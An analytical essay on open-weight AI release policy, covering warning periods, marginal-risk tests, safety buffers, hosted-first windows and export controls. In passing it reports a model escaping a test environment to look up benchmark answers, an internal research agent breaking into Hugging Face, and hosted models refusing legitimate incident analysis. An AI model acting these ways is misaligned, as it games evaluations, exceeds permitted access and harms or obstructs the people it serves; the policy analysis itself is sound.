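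Some people want to oppose fairly harmless releases now, to set a precedent for dangerous ones later. Greenblatt rejects this because it means a big political fight for a small and doubtful gain. But if people wait to object until a release is clearly harmful, they have to be able to recognise that release, and they need evidence from earlier releases to do so.

### What makes a release an observation point

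A release is a real observation point if its results arrive before the next release decision, if a dangerous model would probably have shown signs by then, and if the lesson also applies to the next model.

Automated cyber tests usually give results in time, but laboratory trials and investigations of misuse usually don't. Suppose that discovering an attack takes three months on average, with the same chance of discovery every day. Investigators would find 45% of the attacks that began on release day before the next record, 55 days later. If releases were monthly, they would find 28% before the next one.

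A model that helps with biological attacks is less likely to have shown signs of danger than one that helps with cyberattacks, because biological attacks are much rarer. If Greenblatt's estimate is right and the models add 0.33 percentage points to the yearly chance of a COVID-like pandemic, they would cause none in more than 99 years out of 100.

Lessons from one release are most likely to apply to the next when the two models are similar. OpenAI cautions that insights from earlier models or different training methods are useful but not definitive for later ones. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the affected tests after any material change in training data, post-training, architecture, tools or release method, instead of relying on earlier assessments. For example, post-training alone made GLM-5.3 much better at writing exploits than GLM-5.2.

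GLM-5.2 was a reasonable observation point for Kimi K3, at least for cyber tests. AISI published its GLM-5.2 results ten days before the planned release of Kimi K3's weights, and Kimi K3 turned out to be only moderately better at hacking. Kimi K3 was a poor observation point for GLM-5.3. Its test results came out in good time, but it had never built a complete exploit on ExploitBench. Five weeks later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview.

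### How much should a quiet period reassure anyone?

Suppose that people see a 20% chance that current open models are already dangerous. They then watch for several periods and nothing happens. If a dangerous model would reveal itself in any one period with probability v, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the models are dangerous after n quiet periods:

$$\frac{0.2\,(1-v)^n}{0.2\,(1-v)^n+0.8}$$

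Let v be the chance that a dangerous model shows detectable signs of danger in a given period. If v is 10%, five quiet periods lower the estimated probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 13%, but if v is 50%, they lower it to under 1%. The same uneventful record can therefore be nearly worthless or very reassuring, depending on v.

This calculation assumes the models stay the same, but open-weight developers keep publishing stronger ones. Suppose each new model has a 2% chance of being the first dangerous one if its predecessors were safe. The table shows the estimates after five quiet periods, with a new release after each. The 3% row corresponds to the earlier example of three attempts to make a biological weapon, each with a 1% chance of discovery.

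| Chance that a dangerous model reveals itself in one period | Estimate after five quiet periods, same models | Estimate for the sixth model, if each new one may cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 18% | 25% |
| 10% | 13% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 5% |

In the middle row, the estimate is the same after five quiet periods as it was at the start, because each new release adds as much risk as the previous quiet period removed. In the top row, people should be more worried after five quiet periods than they were at the start. If releases continue in this way and every period is quiet, the estimate settles at c/v, where c is the chance that a new model is the first to cross the line. That is 67% in the top row, 20% in the middle row and 4% in the bottom row. All these inputs are invented, but the ratio shows that a long quiet record never brings the estimate down to zero.

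Releasing more often doesn't help much here. Suppose the five periods in the middle row last two months each, and developers switch to monthly releases. The same ten months now contain ten releases, but people have no more time to misuse the models or get caught. Each month has about a 5% chance of revealing a danger, compared with 10% for each two-month period, so the estimate for unchanged models is still 13%. Someone who gave each of the ten quiet releases the full 10% would get 8% and be falsely reassured. Smaller steps also make each new model less likely to cross the line, but since c and v both fall by about half, their ratio hardly changes.

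Tests are a partial exception because evaluators can test every new model, as in the earlier calculation about missed faults. But this helps only if they have time to test each release properly.

### How marginal-risk tests drift

Many developers judge a release by its marginal risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favors this measure for risks that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, but recommends that developers state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

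Small permitted steps add up when the baseline includes other open models. Suppose a rule allows any model that scores no more than 2 ECI points above the best open model. If every developer uses the full allowance, six releases a year add 12 points without anyone breaking the rule. That is almost as fast as the 14 points a year that leading models have been gaining. It would also cross the 11.3-point gap between first visible misuse and an unacceptable release in the two-monthly example. If five points still mean roughly a doubling in task length, after a year models could complete tasks about five times as long.

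Such a rule limits the size of each step but not the number of steps, so it gets weaker as releases become more frequent. Monthly releases could add 24 points a year. A developer with a model 5.3 points ahead of the rest, as Kimi K3 was, could comply by publishing two intermediate versions first. The same model would still be released, and people would learn nothing from the intermediate versions unless they had time to study them.

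*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a possible "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises without anyone detecting it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects most strongly to developers comparing each open-weight release only with their own previous one. It calls this a "slippery slope" and warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk.

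The problem extends beyond open-weight developers. Google DeepMind's safety framework lets the company justify a deployment partly by how little risk it adds relative to competitors' models. Because of this, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lowered the company's score for defining acceptable risk.

### Thinking Machines and Inkling

On 15 July 2026 Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, released the weights of its first model, Inkling. The decision shows both how reasonable a marginal-risk test can be and where it leads. Murati was at OpenAI when it withheld the full version of GPT-2. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines might not make its later models open.

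Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, were not among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether releasing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Because it didn't think comparing dangerous capabilities was enough, it also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of running and customising it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

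Thinking Machines tested the models for dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, for willingness to help with harmful requests, and for responses to harmful text, images and audio in 17 languages. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release: FAR.AI on weapons and hacking, Apollo Research on scheming and sabotage, Scale AI on general misuse, and Handshake AI on the safety of vulnerable users. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the weapons and hacking tests. It published the weights because none of the tests showed a material increase in risk over existing open models.

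The company also took some care over timing, holding back the weights of Inkling-Small until testing was complete when it released Inkling (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*). But Willison found Inkling's model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American developers, which made the decision harder for outsiders to check. And removing a model's refusals is a weaker test than OpenAI's gpt-oss study, in which OpenAI also trained the model to be better at hacking and biology.

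The conclusion seems sound for Inkling itself. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 a month earlier, and Raschka puts Inkling in roughly the same size class as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. An attacker who wanted a model of that kind already had several to choose from.

The same reasoning would have allowed the release of a much more capable model a few weeks later. On 15 July, the best open-weight score on ExploitBench was GLM-5.2's 24.4%, by Z.ai's measurements. A new model scoring 54% would have more than doubled that, and Thinking Machines would presumably have found a material increase in risk. On 28 August, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4%. After that, a developer could apply the same test to a model scoring 54% and find no increase in risk. Such a model would be as dangerous as it would have been in July, except that defenders had a few more weeks to prepare.

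Thinking Machines expects its approach to change as its models near the frontier. It says it has not decided what evidence should justify wider access or what change in capability should make it pause, and it plans to publish stop conditions later. Until it does, its test can show that a release is no worse than its predecessors, but not how much danger the company would eventually accept in a model it publishes.

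### Does one developer's restraint matter?

Developers can reply that if an equivalent model is already available, holding theirs back protects nobody and deprives honest users of a useful tool. This argument is strong for a model like Inkling, but weaker when the model is ahead of what is already available or when the developer relies on equivalents that don't exist yet.

GLM-5.3, for example, was better at writing exploits than any other open-weight model when Z.ai published it in August, and it still led the open models on the Cyber ECI in October. If Z.ai had withheld the weights, attackers would probably have had to wait at least another month for a comparable open model. In the worked example, the policy gains a month when the whole field moves from two-monthly to monthly releases. A developer in the lead can therefore gain about as much time by withholding a model as the whole field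 gains by releasing twice as often.

Equivalence also depends on more than test scores. A model that matches an existing one but costs much less to run can let more attackers use the same capability. Cost may have kept hackers from using Kimi K3 at first, as TeamT5 believed. Inkling-Small uses 12 billion parameters for each word fragment it processes, compared with Inkling's 41 billion. Thinking Machines was therefore right to consider accessibility separately from capability.

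Open releases also help other developers build equivalents. Inkling borrows from the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, and Thinking Machines began Inkling's post-training with examples generated by one of Moonshot's Kimi models, according to Weijin Research's *Thinking Machine Lab's Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* (2026). If DeepSeek and Moonshot had kept those models closed, Inkling might have taken longer or turned out weaker. Nobody knows by how much, since Thinking Machines could have used other models. But a developer can't assume that its competitors' progress is completely independent of its own releases.

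Some developers might go further and argue that a competitor will soon publish an equivalent model anyway. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the risk from models they expect competitors to release, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to, which helps make their predictions come true. A developer can avoid this by comparing its model only with those already available, although that baseline would still rise whenever someone released a model that exceeded it.

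### Economic models of learning

Economists have studied the similar problem of how fast society should adopt a technology while it is still finding out whether the technology is harmful. They reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn by waiting. If the technology is dangerous, a disaster eventually reveals it, and wider use doesn't make the disaster come sooner. Some sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back afterwards. Early adoption therefore increases exposure without teaching people anything more, and the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up as time passes without a disaster.

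In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the initial chance that the technology is dangerous is 20%, and if it is, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Ten years without a disaster lower the estimated chance of danger to about 13%, the same as five quiet periods with a 10% chance of detection in each. Full adoption takes about 40 years when output from the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 when it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the potential damage grows with the technology's capability. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the harm, as open-weight developers do.

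*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that people learn about AI's harms by using it. In its two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it. When society can reverse adoption, this favours adopting quickly and stopping if AI proves harmful. Even someone who expects AI to do more harm than good may then want to try it.

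Irreversibility changes the answer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, with a probability of 20%, harm of 5.5. The expected harm is 1.1, slightly more than the benefit. Suppose also that the second period counts for 95% as much as the first. If society can reverse adoption, full adoption in the first period is worth

$$1-1.1+0.95\times0.8\times1=0.66$$

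because society keeps the technology only if it turns out to be harmless. If it can't reverse adoption, full adoption is worth −0.2, which is worse than doing nothing. The best choice is then to adopt in about 44% of the economy and expand if no harm appears, which is worth 0.07.

Publishing weights rules out that cautious middle option, because a developer can't restrict a downloadable model to 44% of its potential users. It can publish a weaker model first, but that reveals the weaker model's dangers, which may not match those of the stronger one. Gans also finds that when adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn should make optimists more cautious, because good news might soon let them go ahead with more confidence. People who support open releases because they believe present models are safe are optimists in this sense.

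*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date and can never scale it back down, which describes published weights well. Nobody knows at the start whether the technology is good or bad. Scaling it up further increases society's gains if it is good and society's losses if it is bad. The firm is more willing than society to take risks because it doesn't bear all the harm or gets an unusually large share of the gains. The firm and a regulator both learn as the technology scales up and as time passes, and the firm learns at least as much as the regulator.

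Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows, and forbids the firm to go further. It doesn't tax the firm for scaling up below that limit, and it updates the limit as evidence arrives.

Their first theorem shows that this rule gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or how much risk it wants to take. If the firm has no private information, the regulator can't do better than its own preferred path. If the firm goes more slowly than the limit allows, it may have seen bad news or want to wait for more evidence. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, any delay worthwhile for the firm is also worthwhile for society.

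According to the second theorem, when there are finitely many technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that has this guarantee and that the regulator would never later have reason to replace with a better one. The regulator therefore doesn't need to commit to it in advance. Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend the model to let society reduce the danger over time, for example through safety research or new laws. Waiting then gives society time to improve its defences as well as its knowledge.

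Two one-point releases in a month bring the technology to the same level as a single two-point release, so a speed limit alone is no reason to prefer smaller releases. They are better only if something learned after the first could change the decision about the second.

The theoretical model has only one firm, and several parts of the argument no longer hold if many developers release independently. What matters then is the level of the best AI model anyone has published, which a regulator can't control if it can limit only some developers. American and British officials, for example, couldn't have imposed a speed limit on Z.ai.

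Competition also stops one firm's caution from protecting society. In the model, a firm that sees bad news can hold the technology back and keep the option of stopping. But if a competitor is about to publish a similar AI model, the cautious firm gives up its own gains and the technology advances anyway. The developer that is most optimistic or cares least about the harm then sets the pace. Suppose four developers each have a finished model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 19%, almost four times the risk with a single developer.

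A limit that applied to all developers, and changed with the evidence they shared, would restore much of the reasoning that holds for a single firm. Somebody would need the authority to set the limit and a way to check that everyone complied. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave both matters open even for one firm.

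## Which release rules lengthen the warning, and what do they cost?

In the worked example with a release every two months, capability had to take at least 9.7 months to rise from the first visible misuse (A) to an unacceptable release (B). A release rule helps if it makes that rise take longer or shortens one of the delays that must fit within it.

| Rule | What it changes in the inequality | Who uses or proposes it |
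|---|---|---|
| Safety buffer | Lowers A, the level at which people start to respond | Google DeepMind, Meta |
| Regular re-testing | Shortens D, the wait for the next measurement | Microsoft, Anthropic |
| Comparison with a fixed baseline | Stops d, the test's resolution, from hiding a series of small steps | Anthropic |
| Hosted-first release | Starts L and R, evidence and response, before the weights are public | Moonshot, Z.ai |
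| Removal of a dangerous capability | Slows g, the growth rate, for one skill | Moonshot |
| Rules for every developer in a country | Shortens R | China (draft) |

### Safety buffers and re-testing

A safety buffer, the gap between a developer's alert level and the danger level, has to cover the rise in capability between two tests, the rise during the response, and the error of the test. If tests are D months apart, the buffer b must satisfy

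$$b \;\ge\; g(D+R)+d$$

A company that tests more often can use a smaller buffer. With growth of 14 ECI points a year, a three-month response and a test resolution of two points, it needs a buffer of 12.5 points if it tests every six months and 9 points if it tests every three. With the larger buffer, the company has to add safeguards or hold models back nearly 11 months before they become dangerous, compared with less than 8 months for the smaller one.

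The first company rules tied re-testing to growth in effective compute. METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), quotes the wording that had replaced those rules by December 2025.

| Company | Early rule | Rule in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months (2023) | Every fourfold rise, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements |
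| OpenAI | Every twofold rise, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | Every frontier model due for external release, and updates that might plausibly reach a new danger threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold rise, and every three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | First external release, then after meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |

In an example from Anthropic, effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that pace, it doubles in just under four months, quadruples in 7.6 months and grows sixfold in 9.8 months. The three-month limits would therefore usually have prompted a test long before the compute rules of Anthropic and Google DeepMind did. When Anthropic extended its limit to six months, it allowed another 3.5 points of unmeasured progress at the pace in the worked example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind replaced their numerical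 limits with judgements.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised Google DeepMind's newer wording in December 2025 for prompting tests too late. The review also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. It scored twelve companies' frameworks between 8% and 34% overall. None reached 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, which people need to know to check whether a buffer is large enough.

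Some companies still evaluate their models on a regular schedule. Microsoft screens its most capable models at least every six months. The South Korean company Naver aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold.

The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, combines both approaches. Signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they define by time, computing power or stage of development, and a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. They must define at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached, and act if they can foresee that its risks will soon become unacceptable. If the model is among their most capable on the market, they also update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months. But open-weight records have come about every 55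 days, so three could appear between updates.

A buffer also needs a danger level to measure from. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic's February 2026 policy dropped cyberattacks as a category, after an earlier version had left the threshold undecided. The company still tested for cyber skills, but the results no longer triggered any safeguard under the policy. Two months later, it kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale at its own discretion.

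A developer that tests every finished model before publishing its weights needs a buffer only for test error and later improvements in elicitation. In the hacking study described earlier, a larger token budget and a second try at failed tasks added nearly 12 points, equal to ten months of progress. With two more points for test error, the buffer would be about 14 points and would keep the developer's open releases a year behind the level it considers dangerous. Testing with an attacker's budget from the start would make much of that buffer unnecessary.

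Tse and colleagues agree that the danger threshold should be set at a lower capability for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, but they don't say how much lower. They also make the threshold depend on society's resilience, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year might become acceptable once defences improve. That is sensible in principle, but it gives a developer more room to argue for a release it already wants to make.

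Meta's framework, as METR quoted it, has a buffer. Meta would not release a model that significantly helps someone towards a catastrophic attack, even if the model doesn't make the attack possible. It would stop development only if a model uniquely enabled the attack and Meta could not reduce the risk.

### Comparing with a fixed baseline

Frequent small steps can defeat a rule about the speed of progress. Anterola and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to write a common threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. They started from two company rules. Anthropic's threshold was double the normal rate of progress over a year, and OpenAI's was five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If several months means three, both rules describe the same amount of extra progress. With a normal rate of r₀ points a year, Anthropic's rule gives

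$$(2r_0-r_0)\times 1=r_0$$

and OpenAI's gives

$$(5r_0-r_0)\times \tfrac{3}{12}=r_0$$

Anterola and colleagues adopted the fivefold version. For a company's nth leading model, with capability Cₙ and release date tₙ, the rate of progress is

$$r_n=\frac{C_n-C_{n-1}}{t_n-t_{n-1}}$$

The company crosses the threshold if this rate is at least five times r₀ and the two models came out at least three months apart. The second condition stops a short burst from counting as a sustained acceleration, but it also means that a company that releases a leading model every two months never crosses the threshold, however fast its models improve.

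The repair is to look further back. The comparison then uses the most recent earlier model that is at least three months older:

$$r_{n,k}=\frac{C_n-C_{n-k}}{t_n-t_{n-k}}$$

Mythos Preview came out only 61 days after Claude Opus 4.6, so Anterola and colleagues compared it with Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days before Mythos Preview. Capability on Anthropic's index had risen by 16 points, or 43.6 points a year. That was 2.7 times the earlier rate of 16.4, well short of the fivefold threshold. They also recommend fixing the period used to calculate the baseline rate, r₀. If that period kept moving, a steady acceleration would raise the baseline, and growth might never reach the threshold.

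The same loophole would matter for open weights. No two consecutive open-weight records between June 2025 and July 2026 were at least three months apart, so the original rule could not have detected any acceleration across the field. The repaired rule compares Kimi K3 with Kimi K2.6, which was released 98 days before K3's weights. The rise of 6.3 points equals 23 points a year, or 1.7 times the normal rate of 14.

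A fivefold threshold is much too high for misuse, however. It would allow up to 17.5 points of progress in three months, while the gap between A and B in the two-monthly example is only 11.3. Even a lower multiple would miss danger that builds at the normal speed. The best open-weight score rose by 12.5 points between late July 2025 and late July 2026, enough to cross that gap without any acceleration.

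A rule against misuse therefore has to limit the total rise as well as its speed. Anthropic's 2025 policy came close, because it compared each model with the last one to be comprehensively assessed, so a string of minor releases could not reset the baseline. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold.

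For biology, such a rule might forbid open releases more than seven ECI points above the strongest model in the last laboratory trial. Volunteers in the 2025 trial used o3 (147.1), so the limit would have been 154.1, and Kimi K3 would have been the first open model to exceed it. Models take about six months to gain seven points, but that trial took nearly eight months from start to publication, so open releases would stall for about two months in each cycle unless the trials overlapped. ECI is a general index and measures biological skill poorly, so the rule would also sometimes delay a harmless model.

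The cost is much lower for automated tests, because evaluators have to keep the old tests and rerun the old model with current tools and budgets. Open weights make this easier, because anyone can still run the 2025 models exactly as their developers published them. But standards that compare open models with the closed frontier can undo the benefit. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter measures for open models well below that frontier. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the model trailed the best closed score on ExploitBench by 22 percentage points. A developer might therefore have judged it eligible for the lighter measures, although it nearly matched the model Anthropic had withheld in April.

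### Hosted-first release and early access

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can offer the model through its own service or give it to selected defenders. Testing and patching can then start earlier, so each week of early access adds at most a week of warning. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) works out how likely such a period is to protect anyone.

In Commey's model, selected defenders get access immediately and the public gets the weights after T years. The defenders finish deploying their protection at a random time, at a rate of m a year, so they need 1/m years on average. Meanwhile a sophisticated attacker may get an equivalent model by theft, imitation, independent development or another company's release, at a rate of a a year. The head start counts only if the protection is in place before the attacker has a substitute and before the weights are public.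 If both rates are constant and independent, the probability is

$$\frac{m}{m+a}\left(1-e^{-(m+a)T}\right)$$

The fraction is the chance that defenders would win with unlimited time. The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

Commey's baseline assumes that protection takes about five months to deploy on average (m = 2.5) and that a substitute takes about a year to arrive (a = 0.95). These values are illustrative, not measured. The table adds a faster deployment rate (m = 4) and a case in which substitutes arrive as often as new open-weight records, about every 55 days (a = 6.6).

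| Window | m = 2.5, a = 0.95 | m = 4, a = 0.95 | m = 4, a = 6.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days (Kimi K3) | 7% | 11% | 10% |
| 14 days (GLM-5.3) | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| 6 months | 60% | 74% | 38% |
| No limit | 72% | 81% | 38% |

The windows that Moonshot and Z.ai used would therefore have protected only about one deployment in ten. With such short windows, the attacker's speed hardly matters, and the best improvement is faster patching. With a six-month window, half of the benefit disappears if competing substitutes arrive every 55 days, and extending the window cannot restore it. A window must last 71 days at m = 4, or 124 days at Commey's baseline, for an even chance of success. Both are longer than the usual wait for the next open-weight record.

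The constant rate probably makes short windows look more effective than they are, because it lets some defenders finish on the first day. If every deployment took exactly three months, the average when m = 4, a two-week window would protect nobody, while a six-month window would succeed 79% of the time. The model also leaves out patches that don't work and leaks from the selected defenders. Commey recommends ending a window when defenders have reached milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than on a fixed date. This is better for security, but the developer can no longer promise a release date, and slow defenders could delay the release for everyone else.

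Even a short window is useful for testing, as UK AISI and CAISI showed with Kimi K3, but some problems take longer to find. Anyone could already download Kimi K3 by August, when, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), it drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

Waiting to publish the weights does little harm to honest users who can use the hosted service, but more to those who can't send their data to another company. Even after the weights are public, not everyone can run them right away. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for Kimi K3, which a small hospital's security team might not have.

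### The case against withholding

Commey's main argument is that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. State agencies and criminal groups may be able to steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model, but a volunteer who maintains important software often can't. If attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, restriction prolongs the attackers' advantage.

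In Commey's baseline, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders at 0.70. After a year of restriction, 61% of attackers and 50% of defenders would have an equivalent model. Publishing the weights at the start would have given access to the other 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders, so defenders would gain more if the model is equally useful to both.

An incident in July 2026 shows how restrictions can hamper defenders. An autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing open models. OpenAI later identified one of its own internal research models, running with reduced safeguards, as the main cause. When Hugging Face's team tried to analyse the attack, hosted commercial models refused to help because the requests contained real attack commands. The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to help sort through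 more than 17,000 recorded events and finish the analysis.

But the argument does not show that release is better overall. Low-skilled attackers rarely have substitutes, so they gain almost the full benefit of a public model. Sophisticated attackers can also gain more than defenders. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and attackers at only 0.2, release adds 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders. The Hugging Face team needed a capable model it could run privately, which a developer could provide to vetted responders without publishing the weights.

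In Commey's tally of benefits and harms, a defender-first window does slightly better than immediate open release with safeguards and much better than permanent restriction. The best window in the baseline is 1.72 years, about 45 times as long as Z.ai's. Commey cautions against treating that length as a recommendation, because the model allowed at most two years. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was best in 44%, a defender-first window in 31%, permanent restriction in 18%, and release with minimal safeguards in 7%. These shares are not probabilities. Permanent restriction was best in 32% of cases when the assumptions had wider ranges and in 8% when they had narrower ones.

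Commey's argument has least force when a model is months ahead of any substitute, as Mythos Preview was in April.

### Removing a dangerous capability

Moonshot left cyber-related material out of both the training data and the reinforcement learning exercises for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general programming. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

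Moonshot then used its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws to compare the result with a similar version trained without the restrictions. Constantin gives the scores of two other open models on the same test.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the restrictions | 90.5% |

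By Moonshot's standard, the restrictions worked, because the unrestricted version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released version didn't. But the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. On Epoch AI's formula, which relates capability to the odds of success, the restrictions removed about 27% of the improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 and the released version 100 days apart, so at a steady pace the restrictions offset about four weeks of progress. In the inequality, they reduced the growth rate for hacking skills but did not come close to stopping growth.

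The loss to ordinary programming seems modest. Moonshot reported 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just below Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. It's harder to judge what defenders lost, since they use the same skills to find flaws and check whether attackers could exploit them.

The removal may not last. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Kimi K3 had therefore already learned whatever its original training data contained about hacking, and the restrictions mostly withheld further practice. With that practice, Moonshot's unrestricted version reached 90.5% from the same starting point. A well-funded attacker with suitable exercises could try to train the published weights in the same way. This is a realistic concern because GLM-5.3 made its large gain in writing exploits through post-training alone, though such training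 costs far more than removing a model's refusals.

Filtering the training data is more durable than "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a trained model. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning often only hides the knowledge. In one study, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought it back. Another method trains a dangerous capability into a separate part of the model that the developer can leave out of the release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale.

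Filtering is also better suited to biology than to hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still produce a good general assistant. Hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn. Before relying on removal, a developer should let a skilled team try to restore the capability with a realistic budget, then compare the restored score with the danger level.

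Moonshot's standard can also loosen over time, as other tests of marginal risk can. If a competitor published weights that solved 95% of the tasks, Moonshot could release its unrestricted version without extending the frontier.

### Binding many developers in several countries

All of these rules work better if every leading open-weight developer follows them. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies. The list did not include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or Alibaba, the four companies that set every open-weight record from January 2025 to July 2026. Z.ai has since helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, but the framework only makes recommendations.

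Because all four companies are Chinese, a single government could in principle bind them. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI, and that the draft would prohibit exporting 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26. The prohibited technologies include AI for generating and mutating malicious code, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026). AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities would be restricted, so companies could still export them under controls.

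The effect on open weights depends on how officials apply the list, since GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are general models that can write exploits, not dedicated malware generators. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft distinguishes between transferring technology and providing access to it, and would leave some digital services outside the controls on large models. If officials treated publishing weights as a transfer, Chinese developers might keep their most dangerous weights private while still selling hosted access abroad, which would amount to a hosted-first rule with no fixed end.

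China's draft AI cyber export controls have not stopped open releases so far. The draft came 49 days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the draft. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that companies must register certain exports in advance while the final list is pending.

Commey points out that US chip export restrictions may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained. The US government's July 2025 AI plan supports open-weight models at home. The EU can set conditions for companies that want to sell in its market, but people outside the EU can still download weights published by companies that stay out of that market.

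A limit imposed by one country would also gain less time now than it would have in the summer. At the end of July, the best American open model in the release table, Gemma 4 31B, was 15 ECI points behind Kimi K3, or about 13 months of progress. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, and Raschka's measurements put it only about 12 weeks behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, based on when closed models reached each level. If China now stopped all its developers from publishing stronger weights, an American open model might overtake the best Chinese one within a few months. For a limit to last, at least China and the United States would therefore need to apply it, with a shared test for the danger level and some way to check models before their weights are public.
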